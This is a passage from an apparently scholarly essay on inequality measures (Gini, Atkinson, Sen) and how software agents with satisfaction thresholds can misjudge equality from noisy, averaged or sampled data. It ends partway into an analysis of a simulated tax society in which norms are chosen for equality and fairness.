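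Neither rule is obviously right. The extra 20 more than doubles the incomes of the three poorest people in A but raises the richest person's by only half, so it would be odd to deny that incomes have become more equal in some respect. A purely absolute measure will show rising inequality in almost any growing economy, including one where the poor gain proportionally more than the rich. Some researchers have looked for a compromise. *Some axiomatics of inequality measurement, with specific reference to intermediate indices* (2017) describes scale invariance as the overwhelmingly favoured property and replaces it with a less restrictive axiom.

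This dispute matters when an agent's rules make the whole society richer or poorer. Resolving it would not settle the comparison between A and B, because they have the same total and therefore also the same absolute Gini index.

### Dalton, Atkinson and Sen

Hugh Dalton, a British economist and later Chancellor of the Exchequer, argued in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920) that economists care about inequality mainly because of its effect on welfare. According to the HET Website, a history of economic thought, he assumed that total welfare is the sum of individual welfare, and that extra income benefits everyone in the same way, by less the more they already have. On these assumptions, a transfer from rich to poor has to increase total welfare. The transfer principle therefore originally rested on a moral theory and an assumption about human psychology, even though it looks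 like common sense about the word "equality".

Dalton proposed to measure inequality by dividing the welfare that equal incomes would produce by the welfare that actual incomes produce. But welfare has no natural zero, so his ratio can change with the unit of income. If each person's welfare is the logarithm of their income, the ratio for society A is 1.046 with incomes in pounds and 1.018 with incomes in pence. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, avoided this problem by converting welfare back into income, which is why his index uses the equally distributed equivalent.

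Atkinson also argued that the conventional measures contain hidden assumptions about social welfare. He compared inequality with risk. Just as a cautious person prefers a safe income to a gamble with the same average, a society that dislikes inequality prefers an equal distribution to an unequal one with the same total. How cautious to be is a matter of preference and can't be determined statistically. He concluded that people who measure inequality should state their welfare function. Aaberge and colleagues (2017), in a survey of his work, credit this article with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality and note that Kolm had independently published similar ideas a year earlier.

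Calculating the Hoover index, the share of income above the mean, takes only arithmetic. But anyone who concludes from it that A is further from equality than B has decided that the extra 8 for the richest person matters more than the extra 8 for the poorest, and the arithmetic doesn't justify that decision.

Amartya Sen agreed in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) that values enter the measurement, but he doubted that inequality was simply lost welfare. If ε is 0, which represents no aversion to inequality, Atkinson's index is 0 for every distribution, even one where a single person has everything. Yet someone with no objection to inequality can still see that such a society is unequal. Sen considered the concept partly descriptive and partly evaluative, so he thought a welfare formula could not entirely replace it.

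He also thought the concept might be incomplete. People are sure that some distributions are more equal than others, but they have no settled view about many other pairs. A formula that ranks every pair ranks those too, but their ranking comes from the formula rather than from anything people meant by equality.

### Can axioms single out one measure?

Following the economist Rolf Aaberge, Wei (2025) tried to prove that the Gini index is the only inequality measure that satisfies a short list of axioms. The proof relied on two intermediate theorems, but Wei has since found counterexamples to both. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (Wei 2026) offers a new proof that doesn't rely on either theorem.

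The axioms apply to Lorenz curves. They require a consistent ranking of all curves, with no sudden jumps, in which at least one curve ranks above another. A curve that is nowhere below another must also rank at least as high. The last two axioms, independence and dual independence, concern mixtures. Mixing A and B in equal parts means averaging their incomes rank by rank, which gives 8, 14, 16, 26 and 36. Independence requires the order of two societies to stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third society, so a mixture of two equally unequal societies must be as unequal as they are. The Gini index satisfies this axiom, and the mixture of A and B again scores 0.272. Atkinson's index violates it, because mixing two different societies with the same mean and the same score always gives a lower score.

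Dual independence is the same requirement applied to the curves with their axes swapped, so that they show what share of the population, counting from the poorest, is needed to reach each share of income. Wei proves that only the Gini ordering satisfies all the axioms.

Wei says that the dominance axiom contains the moral judgement and that the other axioms are structural. The article's mathematics suggests that the others do more than that. Dominance cannot rank A and B, because their Lorenz curves cross, so their equal score must come from the other axioms. Wei considers measures that multiply each point of the Lorenz curve by a weight, including weights that grow without limit towards the poorest. These measures satisfy every axiom except dual independence, which requires the weight to be the same everywhere. Dual independence therefore excludes the S-Gini index with α = 3, which rates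 B as more unequal because it gives more weight to the poorest. A designer who wants that extra weight has a good reason to reject dual independence, however natural the axiom looks mathematically.

In a 2026 article on evaluating income distributions, Kot instead leaves the choice open. He describes two types of social planner. One is averse to income inequality, to a degree measured by ε, and the other is averse to inequality of rank, to a degree measured by ν. Any member of society could be the planner, so each parameter has many possible values. Kot links the two types so that one planner's parameter determines the other's.

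A translation like this would help people who argue in different terms, but it may depend on the society. For example, A and B both have a Gini index of 0.272, but Atkinson's index reaches that value at an ε of about 1.4 in B and a little above 3 in A. An agent also can't use the translation to decide which member of society should be the planner.

### Ranking fewer pairs or reporting more measures

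A cautious designer could let the agent rank two distributions only when one Lorenz-dominates the other. Everyone who accepts the transfer principle, scale invariance and replication would then agree with the ranking. (Whether the public accepts them is an empirical question.) Atkinson proved that when the two distributions have the same mean, the ranking also holds for any degree of aversion to inequality.

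Some policies pass this test easily. If everyone in society A pays 30 per cent of their income in tax and the proceeds are shared equally, incomes become 14.4, 14.4, 14.4, 22.8 and 34. The Lorenz curve moves 30 per cent of the way to the diagonal at every point, so the new distribution dominates the old one.

The taxed version of A still does not dominate B. Its richest person has 34 per cent of the income, compared with 32 per cent in B, so the Lorenz curves cross near the top. But its Gini index is lower, at 0.190 against 0.272, and its poorest member has more than three times as much as B's. Apart from the top share itself, only measures that give very heavy weight to the highest incomes, such as GE(6) but not GE(5), rank the taxed society as more unequal. Few people would want an agent to avoid saying which society is more equal just because GE(6) gives a different ranking.

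Many people think that a transfer between two poor people matters more than an equal transfer between two rich people with the same income gap, and adding this judgement would resolve the case. If two societies have the same mean income and their curves cross once, every measure that reflects this judgement and satisfies the earlier axioms ranks the society whose curve starts higher as less unequal, provided that its variance is no greater. The taxed version of A has a variance of 60 and B has 96, so all these measures rank taxed A as less unequal. The original A has a variance of 122, so its comparison with B remains unresolved.

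Lorenz dominance has another drawback for the agents in the 2023 proposal, because it can rank distributions but doesn't give them the scores that a satisfaction threshold needs. An agent could determine that one tax rule leads to more equality than another, but not whether the present distribution is equal enough. Atkinson (1987) made a similar point about poverty, writing that only comparisons may be possible where people disagree about the poverty line.

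The alternative is to report several measures. Sen suggested ranking two distributions only when all the measures on a chosen list agree. This ranks more pairs than Lorenz dominance does, because the list can leave out extreme measures such as GE(6). But someone still has to choose the list, and the measures on most sensible lists would disagree about A and B.

Counting how many measures rank A or B as more unequal would not help much. In the first table of results, four measures rank A as more unequal and three rank B as more unequal. Without the Palma ratio and the top share, which both depend mainly on the incomes of the richest, the count would be three to two for B. Anyone who wanted a particular result could get it by adding a few more measures that favor it.

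A person reading the results can learn from the disagreement that the two societies differ at both ends of the income distribution. An agent that has to choose between two tax rules also needs either a rule for breaking the tie or permission to hand the decision back. Handing it back fits the design of Montes and colleagues better, since they want people to keep control of what a value means. The agent could ask people whether they would take a total of 16 from the three people in the middle to give 8 to the poorest and 8 to the richest, instead of asking them to pick an index.

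## The agent's threshold when it sees incomes imperfectly

We compared societies A and B as if the agent knew every income exactly. Montes and colleagues do not discuss errors in the agent's perception of wealth. A real agent might misread incomes, know them only as probabilities or see only some of the people. Each problem can shift the index, often in a predictable direction. The agent can then misjudge whether a society meets the threshold, even if everyone agrees on the threshold and the formula.

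### Random errors add inequality

Suppose everyone in a large society has an income of 20, but the agent reads each income with an independent random error. The errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The true Gini index is 0, but the agent measures a Gini index above 0 because its readings differ.

For normally distributed readings with standard deviation σ, two randomly drawn readings differ by 2σ/√π on average. The Gini index is half this gap divided by the mean μ, so

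G = σ/(μ√π)

Here the measured G is 4/(20 × 1.772), or about 0.11, so 1 − G is about 0.89. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 on 1 − G would judge this society too unequal, even though its actual incomes are perfectly equal.

Economists often model real incomes with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of incomes follow the bell curve. If σ now stands for the standard deviation of these logarithms, then G = erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function. An error that multiplies each income by a random factor adds the square of its own log standard deviation to σ². With a true σ of 0.6, the index is 0.329. An error with a log standard deviation of 0.3, which typically puts a reading off by around 30 per cent, raises σ to √(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.671 and the index to 0.365. If the designer has set the threshold at 0.35, the agent will act against a society whose true index is below it.

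| True σ | True G | G with a log error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.168 |
| 0.3 | 0.168 | 0.236 |
| 0.6 | 0.329 | 0.365 |
| 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.498 |

The same error distorts the index most in the most equal societies, so it hides some progress. A reform that cut the true index from 0.329 to 0.168 would appear to cut it only from 0.365 to 0.236.

Switching to another inequality measure would not solve the problem. Independent errors of this kind push the Lorenz curve away from the diagonal, which raises every inequality measure that satisfies the transfer principle, scale invariance and replication.

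One large error can distort the Gini index more than many small ones. If 100 people each have 20 and a missing decimal point turns one record into 2,000, the index jumps from 0 to 0.49. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) cites a 1996 analysis by Cowell and Victoria-Feser, which found that rare, large errors can bias measures that satisfy both the transfer principle and decomposability, such as the Theil index. The 2025 article deals with people who use several identities, which can mislead an agent even when every amount is correct. Suppose three people have 10, 20 and 30, and the richest splits the money evenly across three accounts. An agent that mistakes accounts for people will see 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, and the index will fall from 0.222 to 0.133.

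Errors that many people share tend to do less harm. *Social Network Structure, Wealth, and Wealth Inequality Across Cultures* (2026) calculated household wealth from the value of people's possessions. It tested the results by multiplying the value of each kind of item by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, repeating this 50 times for every community, and the Gini indices changed little. Overvaluing goats, for example, raises the recorded wealth of every household that owns them, so it creates no difference between two households with the same possessions.

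Errors can also depend on income. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) compares earnings reported in a German survey with administrative records. Of twenty groups ranked by earnings, all but the lowest two understated their pay on average, and the understatement in euros tended to grow with earnings. This pattern can narrow the spread of reported incomes and lower the index, while random error raises it. In the lognormal example, the two effects would cancel if the pattern narrowed the spread of log incomes by 13 per cent. A designer therefore can't assume that errors in the data always exaggerate inequality.

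### Averaging removes inequality

Averaging out the uncertainty before computing the index can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent knows that one of two people has 30 and the other has 10, but has no idea which is which. Averaged over the two possibilities, each person has 20, and the Gini index of (20, 20) is 0. The actual index is 0.25 in either case, and an agent gets this correct value if it computes the index for each possibility and then averages the results.

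A more sophisticated agent can make the same mistake. If it knows how noisy its readings are, it can improve each one by moving it towards the average, because an unusually high reading is probably too high. In the lognormal example, these improved estimates give an index of 0.296, compared with 0.365 for the raw readings and a true value of 0.329. Each estimate is the best available for that person, but the estimates as a group are too similar. To estimate the index correctly, the agent should generate many complete lists of incomes that fit its readings, compute the index for each list and average the results. In a large population, this gives 0.329.

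Averaging incomes within groups has the same effect. Four people with incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 have a Gini index of 0.25. If the agent only knows that the poorer two average 15 and the richer two average 35, it will compute 0.20. *A simple correction to remove the bias of the gini coefficient* (Ourti and Clarke, 2011) proposes a correction that needs only the number of people in each group. In tests on simulated, European and American data, it removed much of the bias but not all.

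### Equal prospects and equal outcomes

Someone might defend the answer of 0 for the two people by saying that they have the same prospects. Economists and philosophers distinguish equality of prospects (ex ante equality) from equality of outcomes (ex post equality). The table compares three rules for paying two people.

| Rule | Possible results | Gini of average incomes | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
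| The first person always gets more | (30, 10) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A coin toss decides who gets more | (30, 10) or (10, 30) | 0 | 0.25 |
| A coin toss sets the same pay for both | (30, 30) or (10, 10) | 0 | 0 |

People who care about prospects think the second rule is much fairer than the first, because it gives both people the same chance. This is why we sometimes use lotteries for things we can't divide, such as school places. People who care about outcomes reply that the second rule still leaves one person with 10 and the other with 30, and that having had a chance at 30 doesn't help the loser pay the rent. They prefer the third rule, but the Gini index of average incomes doesn't distinguish it from the second. Anyone who thinks both kinds of equality matter needs both columns.

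However, this debate does not justify averaging over the agent's ignorance. If the incomes are already fixed, one of the two people is poor now, and the agent's uncertainty about which one doesn't give that person any chance of having 30. The argument from prospects is relevant only when the agent compares rules whose results really depend on chance. There, averaging the scores of the possible outcomes, as Montes's thesis does, amounts to agreeing with the people who care about outcomes.

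### Two readings of "satisfied"

An agent that computes the Gini index G separately for each possible income distribution gets several scores to compare with one threshold. Suppose G is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, and the threshold on 1 − G is 0.6. The possible scores are then 0.8 and 0.5, with an average of 0.65. The agent could apply the threshold to this expected score, which passes, or it could consider the probability that the society passes, which is one half.

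The second reading is not always stricter. If the index is 0.38 with probability 0.9 and 0.8 with probability 0.1, the expected score is 0.578 and the agent is dissatisfied, even though the society has a 90 per cent chance of passing.

The threshold exists to let the agent stop at a satisfactory level, which favours the probability reading. With an expected score, the extra 0.2 above the threshold in one possible case makes up for a failure in another, even though people in the failed case gain nothing from the surplus.

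But the probability reading treats a score of 0.59 as being as bad as a score of 0.2. A designer who objects to this could use the expected shortfall, which weights each failing score's distance below the threshold by its probability. The shortfall is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 in the first example and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 in the second, so the two cases are nearly equally worrying. The 2023 proposal does not specify which reading to use, and a programmer who simply compares two numbers will probably end up using the expected score.

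### Small samples and very large fortunes

An agent may read incomes correctly but see only a few of them. Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, showed that the index is too low on average in small populations when incomes follow any of three common distributions, and argued that the problem is far more general. Davidson (2008), in *Reliable Inference for the Gini Index*, showed that the bias for n randomly drawn incomes is approximately −G/n, where G is the index for the whole population. Multiplying the sample's index by n/(n − 1) removes most of this bias.

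Suppose incomes in a large population follow an exponential distribution, in which many people have little and a few have a lot. The population's Gini index is then 0.5. Random samples of ten people have an average index of 0.45, and samples of five average 0.40. If an agent's sample shrank from ten people to five, inequality would therefore appear to fall, on average, even though nobody's income had changed. Deltas reports that researchers studying industry concentration have often misread trends because of this bias.

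With five people, the correction multiplies 0.40 by 5/4 and gives 0.5 again. On average, it is exact for the exponential distribution but only approximate for most others, and Deltas found that the remaining bias can go in either direction. *A discreet approach to study the distribution-free downward biases of Gini coefficient* (2013) notes that researchers disagree about both the size of these biases and how to correct them.

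The same factor violated the replication condition when it was applied to whole societies. It is appropriate if the five people are a sample from a larger population. If they are the whole society, as in many simulations with software agents, there is nothing to estimate and the agent should leave the factor out.

The correction also fails when a few people have enormous fortunes. In *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017) simulated samples from a Pareto distribution, a standard model of great wealth, with a true index of 0.833. Even with the n/(n − 1) correction, samples of 1,000 people averaged 0.711, and samples of ten million averaged only 0.802. The largest fortunes account for much of the inequality, and most samples contain none of them. An agent with a threshold of 0.75 would usually accept this society after seeing 1,000 people.

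Fontanari and colleagues suggest estimating the shape of the Pareto distribution from the sample and then calculating the index from that shape. This gave 0.833 on average from 1,000 observations. The method depends on choosing the right type of distribution, and an ordinary sample contains little evidence about the fortunes that matter most.

### Agents that see only their neighbours

The corrections for small samples assume that the agent sees people at random. An agent that knows only the people it trades or works with may see a very different selection. Schulz, Mayerhoffer and Gebhard (2022), in *A Network-Based Explanation of Inequality Perceptions*, simulated 1,000 agents that know only their own incomes and those of their contacts. Each agent picks five contacts, and others may also pick it. The chance of picking someone is proportional to

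exp(−ρ × income difference)

where ρ measures homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people. If ρ is 0, everyone is equally likely to be picked. If ρ is 4, a person whose income differs by the population's mean income is less than 2 per cent as likely to be picked as someone with the same income.

Each agent then computes the Gini index of its own small circle, with a small-sample correction. The true index was about 0.507. When the agents picked contacts at random, their estimates were right on average. With homophily, they severely underestimated inequality, even though each processed its information correctly. Changing the number of contacts made little difference, as long as it stayed small relative to the population.

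In this model, rising inequality also makes the circles more segregated, because the income differences that discourage contact grow. An agent's estimate may therefore stay much the same while the true index rises, and if it has a threshold, it could remain satisfied throughout. Schulz and colleagues present the model as a possible explanation of why people misjudge inequality, but have not shown that it is the actual one. For an artificial agent, however, the same calculation applies whenever its data come from such circles.

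A local view can also suggest a gap that doesn't exist. *Perceived Fairness in Networks* (2025) describes simulations of 400 people in two groups, where people compare their own outcomes with the average among their neighbours. As the groups became more segregated, the perceived gap grew almost linearly while the true gap stayed close to zero. So to predict the direction of the error, a designer needs to know what the agent compares as well as whether its data come from a segregated network.

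### The chance of a wrong verdict

Even without bias, estimates will vary from one sample to the next. Suppose they are right on average and follow a bell curve with standard error s, which is the standard deviation of the estimates over many samples. If the true index lies at a distance d from the line, the chance of a wrong verdict is

Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With s = 0.02, the results are as follows.

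| Distance from the line | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31% |
| 0.02 | 16% |
| 0.04 | 2.3% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% |

For exponential incomes, Davidson's formula gives a standard error of about 0.289/√n, or 0.029 for 100 people. To keep the chance of a wrong verdict at 5 per cent when the true index is 0.02 from the line, the agent needs a random sample of about 560 people. If the index is 0.01 from the line, it needs about 2,250.

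In Davidson's simulations, the bell curve described the standardised errors well for exponential incomes, even in samples as small as ten. For Pareto incomes with the heaviest tail tested, the standardised errors in samples of 100 had a variance of 3.1, rather than the 1 that the bell curve implies. The agent would be far too confident if it used Φ(−d/s) in such a society.

Bias makes the agent wrong more often. In the lognormal example, the true index of 0.329 is about 0.021 below the line at 0.35, so an unbiased agent with s = 0.02 would be wrong 14 per cent of the time. The index calculated from noisy incomes averages 0.365, which is above the line, so with the same s the agent is wrong 77 per cent of the time. If it then observes many more people in the same noisy way and reduces s to 0.005, it will be more confident but wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

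Having several agents vote on a norm reduces only some kinds of error. A majority of eleven agents will be wrong about 8 per cent of the time if each has an independent 30 per cent chance of being wrong. But if a shared bias makes each agent wrong 77 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong even more often than a single agent. Schulz and colleagues similarly distinguish uninformed voters, whose errors cancel out, from misinformed voters, whose errors are in the same direction.

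### Correcting the measurement

The most direct way to correct for noise is to subtract its variance. In the lognormal example, the readings have a log variance of 0.45, of which the error contributes 0.09. Subtracting that leaves 0.36, so σ is 0.6 and the Gini index is 0.329 again.

The agent has to know the size of the error. If it assumes a log error of 0.2 instead of 0.3, it gets an index of 0.349, and if it assumes 0.4, it gets 0.297. It can estimate the error by taking two independent readings of each income and measuring how much they typically differ. A careful audit of a random sample, like the one Dell and Rambachan recommend, would also reveal errors that depend on income. Repeated readings can miss these errors because people may misreport in the same way each time.

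Repeated readings reduce the noise as well. If the agent averages the logarithms of two readings for each person, the error variance halves and the index falls from 0.365 to 0.347. With four readings, it falls to 0.338. Averaging within each person's data does not remove the real differences between people. An agent with a limited budget has to divide it between seeing more people, which reduces the standard error, and measuring each person better, which reduces the bias.

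Corrections of this kind don't fix a segregated view, because the incomes the agent sees may all be correct. The agent has to sample people outside its own circle or use data from somebody else's random sample.

### Acting on an uncertain verdict

Some error will remain, so the designer also has to decide what the agent should do when it isn't sure. One option is to require at least 90 per cent confidence, for example, that the society passes. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) describe a related engineering practice in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, where designers check whether all or most runs of a system will meet a specification. They point out that such a guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system. Similarly, the agent's confidence would be unreliable if it were based on wrong assumptions about the agent's errors.

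Suppose the line is at 0.40, s is 0.02, and the agent has no other information about the true index. Its estimate must be 0.374 or less for it to be 90 per cent confident that the society passes, and 0.426 or more for it to be 90 per cent confident that the society fails. The designer has to decide what the agent does when its estimate falls between those figures. It will intervene if it must prove that inequality is acceptable, but not if it must prove that inequality is excessive.

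That choice affects places with poor data most. In a village where s is 0.05, an agent that demands proof of equality will intervene if its Gini estimate is above 0.336. Villagers could then face a new tax mainly because few of them filled in a form.

An agent that checks repeatedly may also keep reversing its decision. If the true index stays at exactly 0.40 and the agent makes an independent estimate every month, its decision will change in half of all months, and it might introduce and abolish the same tax several times a year. Separate thresholds for introducing and abolishing the tax prevent much of this, much as a thermostat uses separate temperatures for switching on and off. If the agent introduces the tax at 0.42 and abolishes it only at 0.38, its decision will change in about 16 per cent of months. With thresholds of 0.44 and 0.36, it will change in about 2 per cent. But the agent's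 behaviour between the thresholds then depends on its history. Two societies with an index of 0.40 may have different taxes because one used to be more unequal.

The designer can also weight each kind of error by how bad it is. If a needless intervention has weight 1 and a missed failure has weight 3, the agent should act whenever the probability that the society fails is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. With s = 0.02, this means acting on any estimate above about 0.387. The effect is the same as moving the line, but people can see why the designer moved it and argue about the weights.

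The harm of a wrong verdict may vary with the distance d from the line. If the harm is proportional to d, the expected harm is proportional to d × Φ(−d/s), which is greatest at about three-quarters of a standard error from the line and falls towards zero on both sides. The agent is most often wrong very close to the line, but there it matters least whether the society counts as passing. However, a tax that disrupts people's lives harms them just as much when the index is 0.399 as when it is 0.35, so this argument makes only missed failures less worrying.

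### When to look again before acting

The agent can also postpone the decision and collect more information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, studied agents that rely on stored information that may be out of date. In their example, an agent has a customer's address from sixty days ago. It can send ordinary documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The address is equally reliable in both cases, so whether a check is worthwhile also depends on the value of what is being sent.

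A check has value only if it could change what the agent does. If the threshold is a Gini index of 0.40 and the estimate is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.02, another survey would almost certainly still put the index below the threshold, so the agent shouldn't pay for it.

To apply their model to a tax, suppose the agent believes that a society is too unequal but has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Doing nothing costs 1, a survey costs 0.3, and the survey gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. If a mistaken tax would cost less than about 3.1, the agent should introduce the tax immediately. If it would cost between 3.1 and 22, the agent should do the survey first and introduce the tax only if the survey confirms its belief. Above 22, it should do neither. Even if the survey confirmed its belief, a 2.7 per cent chance of a mistake would remain, which is too much risk to justify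 also paying for the survey.

Wang and colleagues let an agent act only if both the expected loss and the probability of serious harm are low enough. These two tests resemble the two readings of a satisfaction threshold, and requiring both avoids choosing between them. In their main test, on simulated tasks with software tools, the method reduced the resources used for checking by about a third compared with a fixed policy. It let the agent proceed in 44 per cent of cases, up from 39 per cent. The agent still held back in most cases, which in a dispute over inequality would leave the present distribution in place.

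### Giving uncertain forecasts less weight

An agent that compares tax rules has to forecast their effects, some of which are much harder to predict than others. It could rely less on an outcome-based score when the outcome is hard to predict. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) develops this idea for agents that combine several ethical theories. Each theory scores the possible actions and has a credence, a weight that represents how many people support it. The agent adjusts each theory's weight for each action according to how reliably it can apply the theory there. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted average score.

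In one example, a small firefighting robot is in a hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of insulin in another. Under a utilitarian theory, which judges actions by their consequences and has a credence of 0.6, saving the insulin is better because many diabetics could die without it. Under a rule-based theory, which has a credence of 0.4, the robot must help the person in immediate danger.

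The insulin matters so much only if the blockade continues, and the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to predict that well. Szabo and Modgil therefore give the utilitarian verdict on the left room a reliability of 0.1, and all other verdicts a reliability of 1. One of their methods multiplies credence by reliability, which gives 0.06 and 0.4 for the left room, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling so that the weights add to 1. A more cautious method takes the smaller of credence and reliability, which gives 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. For the right room, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

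With the cautious method, the left room scores 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would also have done so with the original weights, which give 0.6 and 1.2.

In a second example, the adjustment does change the decision. Both theories are now forms of utilitarianism, and both prefer the left room.

| | Left room: weight | Left room: score | Right room: weight | Right room: score |
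|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The second theory evaluates the right room with a simple rule about saving lives, so that verdict is reliable and gets most of the weight. All the other verdicts depend on difficult predictions. The robot therefore chooses the right room, although both theories rank the left one higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one action above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that both of their methods can violate it.

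They argue that this is acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

I don't think the comparison settles the matter. The robot chooses the right room partly because the second theory gives higher scores to everything. If we subtract 3 from both of that theory's scores, the theory still prefers the left room by the same amount, but the weighted averages become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. Subtracting a constant from one theory's scores can change the choice only because the weights differ between the rooms, so the decision may depend on where somebody happened to put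 the zero on a scale.

A threshold agent would face the same danger if it weighted several measures of equality by how well it could forecast them. Suppose a new tax scores 0.80 on one measure and 0.50 on another, so it beats the present tax, which scores 0.75 and 0.45, on both. If the agent can forecast the new tax's two scores equally well, it weights them equally and gives the new tax 0.65 overall. If it knows the present tax's first score much better than the second, it might weight them 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the present tax a higher overall score of 0.72. The agent can avoid this by using the same weights for both taxes and expressing doubt about a forecast as a wider range of possible scores.

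## A simulated society with tax rules chosen for equality

An agent with perfect data would not misperceive anything, but it would still act only on what its formula includes. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) simulated a society where a program has exact data on everyone's wealth and searches for the tax rules that score best for equality. They extended this experiment in the 2022 article from which the semantics function 1 − 2G is taken.

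### The agents and the norms

The society has 200 agents. Each starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100, and the program sorts them into five groups of 40, from poorest to richest. In every round the agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5 per cent, and the program pays all of it out. Of the 200 agents, 190 always pay the tax. The other ten are evaders, who always try to avoid it but still receive their share of the payout.

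Four norms govern each round. The tax norm sets the fraction of their wealth that agents in each group owe. The redistribution norm sets each group's share of the fund, which its members split equally. The detection norm sets the chance of catching an evader, and the fine norm sets what a caught evader pays on top of the tax, up to everything it owns. Together, the norms have twelve parameters, each between 0 and 1. Montes and Sierra cap the chance of detection at 0.5 to imitate the difficulties real tax authorities face, but they don't present the model as a reliable account of tax policy.

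### How a set of norms gets its score

Montes and Sierra score two values. For equality, they use 1 − 2G. They take fairness to mean that evaders should suffer for their evasion, and score it as

fairness = 2p − 1

where p is the proportion of evaders in the poorest group. The score is 1 if all ten are there. That group has 40 places, so at least 30 law-abiding agents are always in it too.

The alignment of a set of norms N with a value v is the average score of the outcomes that the norms produce:

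Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state)]

Here f_v is the semantics function for the value v, and E is the expected value, which the program estimates from 500 simulated runs of ten rounds each.

The score depends only on the final distribution, so two runs that end in the same distribution get the same score, even if the poorest agents in one had almost nothing for nine rounds. Montes and Sierra mention scoring every state along the way as an alternative. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) evaluates individual steps by whether a norm leads to more preferred states. For example, a 20 per cent income tax changes the state that results when someone receives a salary.

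In 2021, Montes and Sierra defended the program's complete view of the society by pointing out that many tax agencies routinely monitor income. But the fairness score also requires data on who the evaders are. An authority with that data would hardly need to catch evaders by chance, so the scores are better suited to a designer comparing rules in a simulation than to an authority running a real tax.

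### The norms that the search found

The program searches with a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It starts with 100 random sets of norms and simulates each one. To choose a parent, it draws two sets at random and keeps the one with the higher alignment. It blends the numbers of two parents to make new sets, keeps the five best old ones, and repeats the process. It stops when a set scores above 0.9, when 50 rounds bring no improvement, or after 500 rounds.

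Montes and Sierra ran the search for equality, for fairness, and for a combined score that multiplies the two. When both scores are negative, they give the product a minus sign so that failing on both values does not count as a success.

| | Best for equality | Best for fairness | Best for combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 |
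| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 |
| Chance of detection (%) | 44 | 45 | 31 |
| Fine (%) | 61 | 56 | 77 |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

An alignment of 0.95 with equality means an average Gini index of 0.025, down from about 0.33 at the start. The norms produce this through fairly similar tax rates and payouts for all groups, so richer agents pay more but do not get more back. The drop to a combined score of 0.66 is smaller than it seems, because the product of two scores below 1 is smaller than either score. For example, two scores of 0.8 would give 0.64.

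Montes and Sierra call these norms optimal, but the first two searches could stop as soon as they passed 0.9, so better norms may exist. Some details may also be accidental, such as the richest group paying a lower tax rate than the group below it. If nobody evaded tax, a flat rate of 27 per cent with equal payouts would score about 0.975 after ten rounds.

### Rich evaders and poor taxpayers

Under the equality norms, the fairness score is −0.28, so on average 3.6 of the ten evaders end up in the poorest group. In the run that Montes and Sierra plotted, most evaders became the richest agents. In the 2021 article, they wrote that rich evaders clearly offend our sense of a fair tax code, although their formulas do not explicitly capture this.

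Evaders can get rich under the equality norms because the program selected those norms only to lower the Gini index, which does not depend on who owns what. The program measured everyone's wealth correctly, and weak enforcement doesn't explain the result either. Montes and Sierra describe their norms as perfectly enforced, which is true of the 190 agents who always pay but not of the evaders. However, the fairness norms, which the program selected for a different score, have almost the same chance of detection as the equality norms and a lower fine, and they still score 0.93 for fairness.

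The fairness norms also harm honest agents. They tax the two richest groups heavily, because undetected evaders tend to end up there, and send much of the money to the middle group, where most agents are honest. The poorest group pays almost no tax but gets only 2 per cent of the fund. This stops evaders from climbing out of the group, but it also traps the 30 or more honest agents there. The fairness score depends only on the evaders' positions, so it does not fall when punishing evaders keeps honest agents poor.

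Montes and Sierra leave it to the designer to revise the formula if the results are unacceptable, and provide two checks to help.

### Which norm gets the credit

The first check is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the four norms. Suppose the program adds them one at a time and records how much the alignment changes with each addition. A norm's Shapley value is its average change over all 24 possible orders. The formula for norm i in a set of n norms is

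φ_i = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [Algn(S ∪ {i}, v) − Algn(S, v)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other norms, and |S| is the number of norms in S.

The simulation always needs a tax rate and a division of the fund, so a norm cannot be absent. Montes and Sierra instead set an absent norm to a baseline value. The baseline values are no tax, no detection, no fine, and a fifth of the fund for each group. With all four norms at the baseline, the society never changes. The Shapley values add up to the improvement over this state.

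| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
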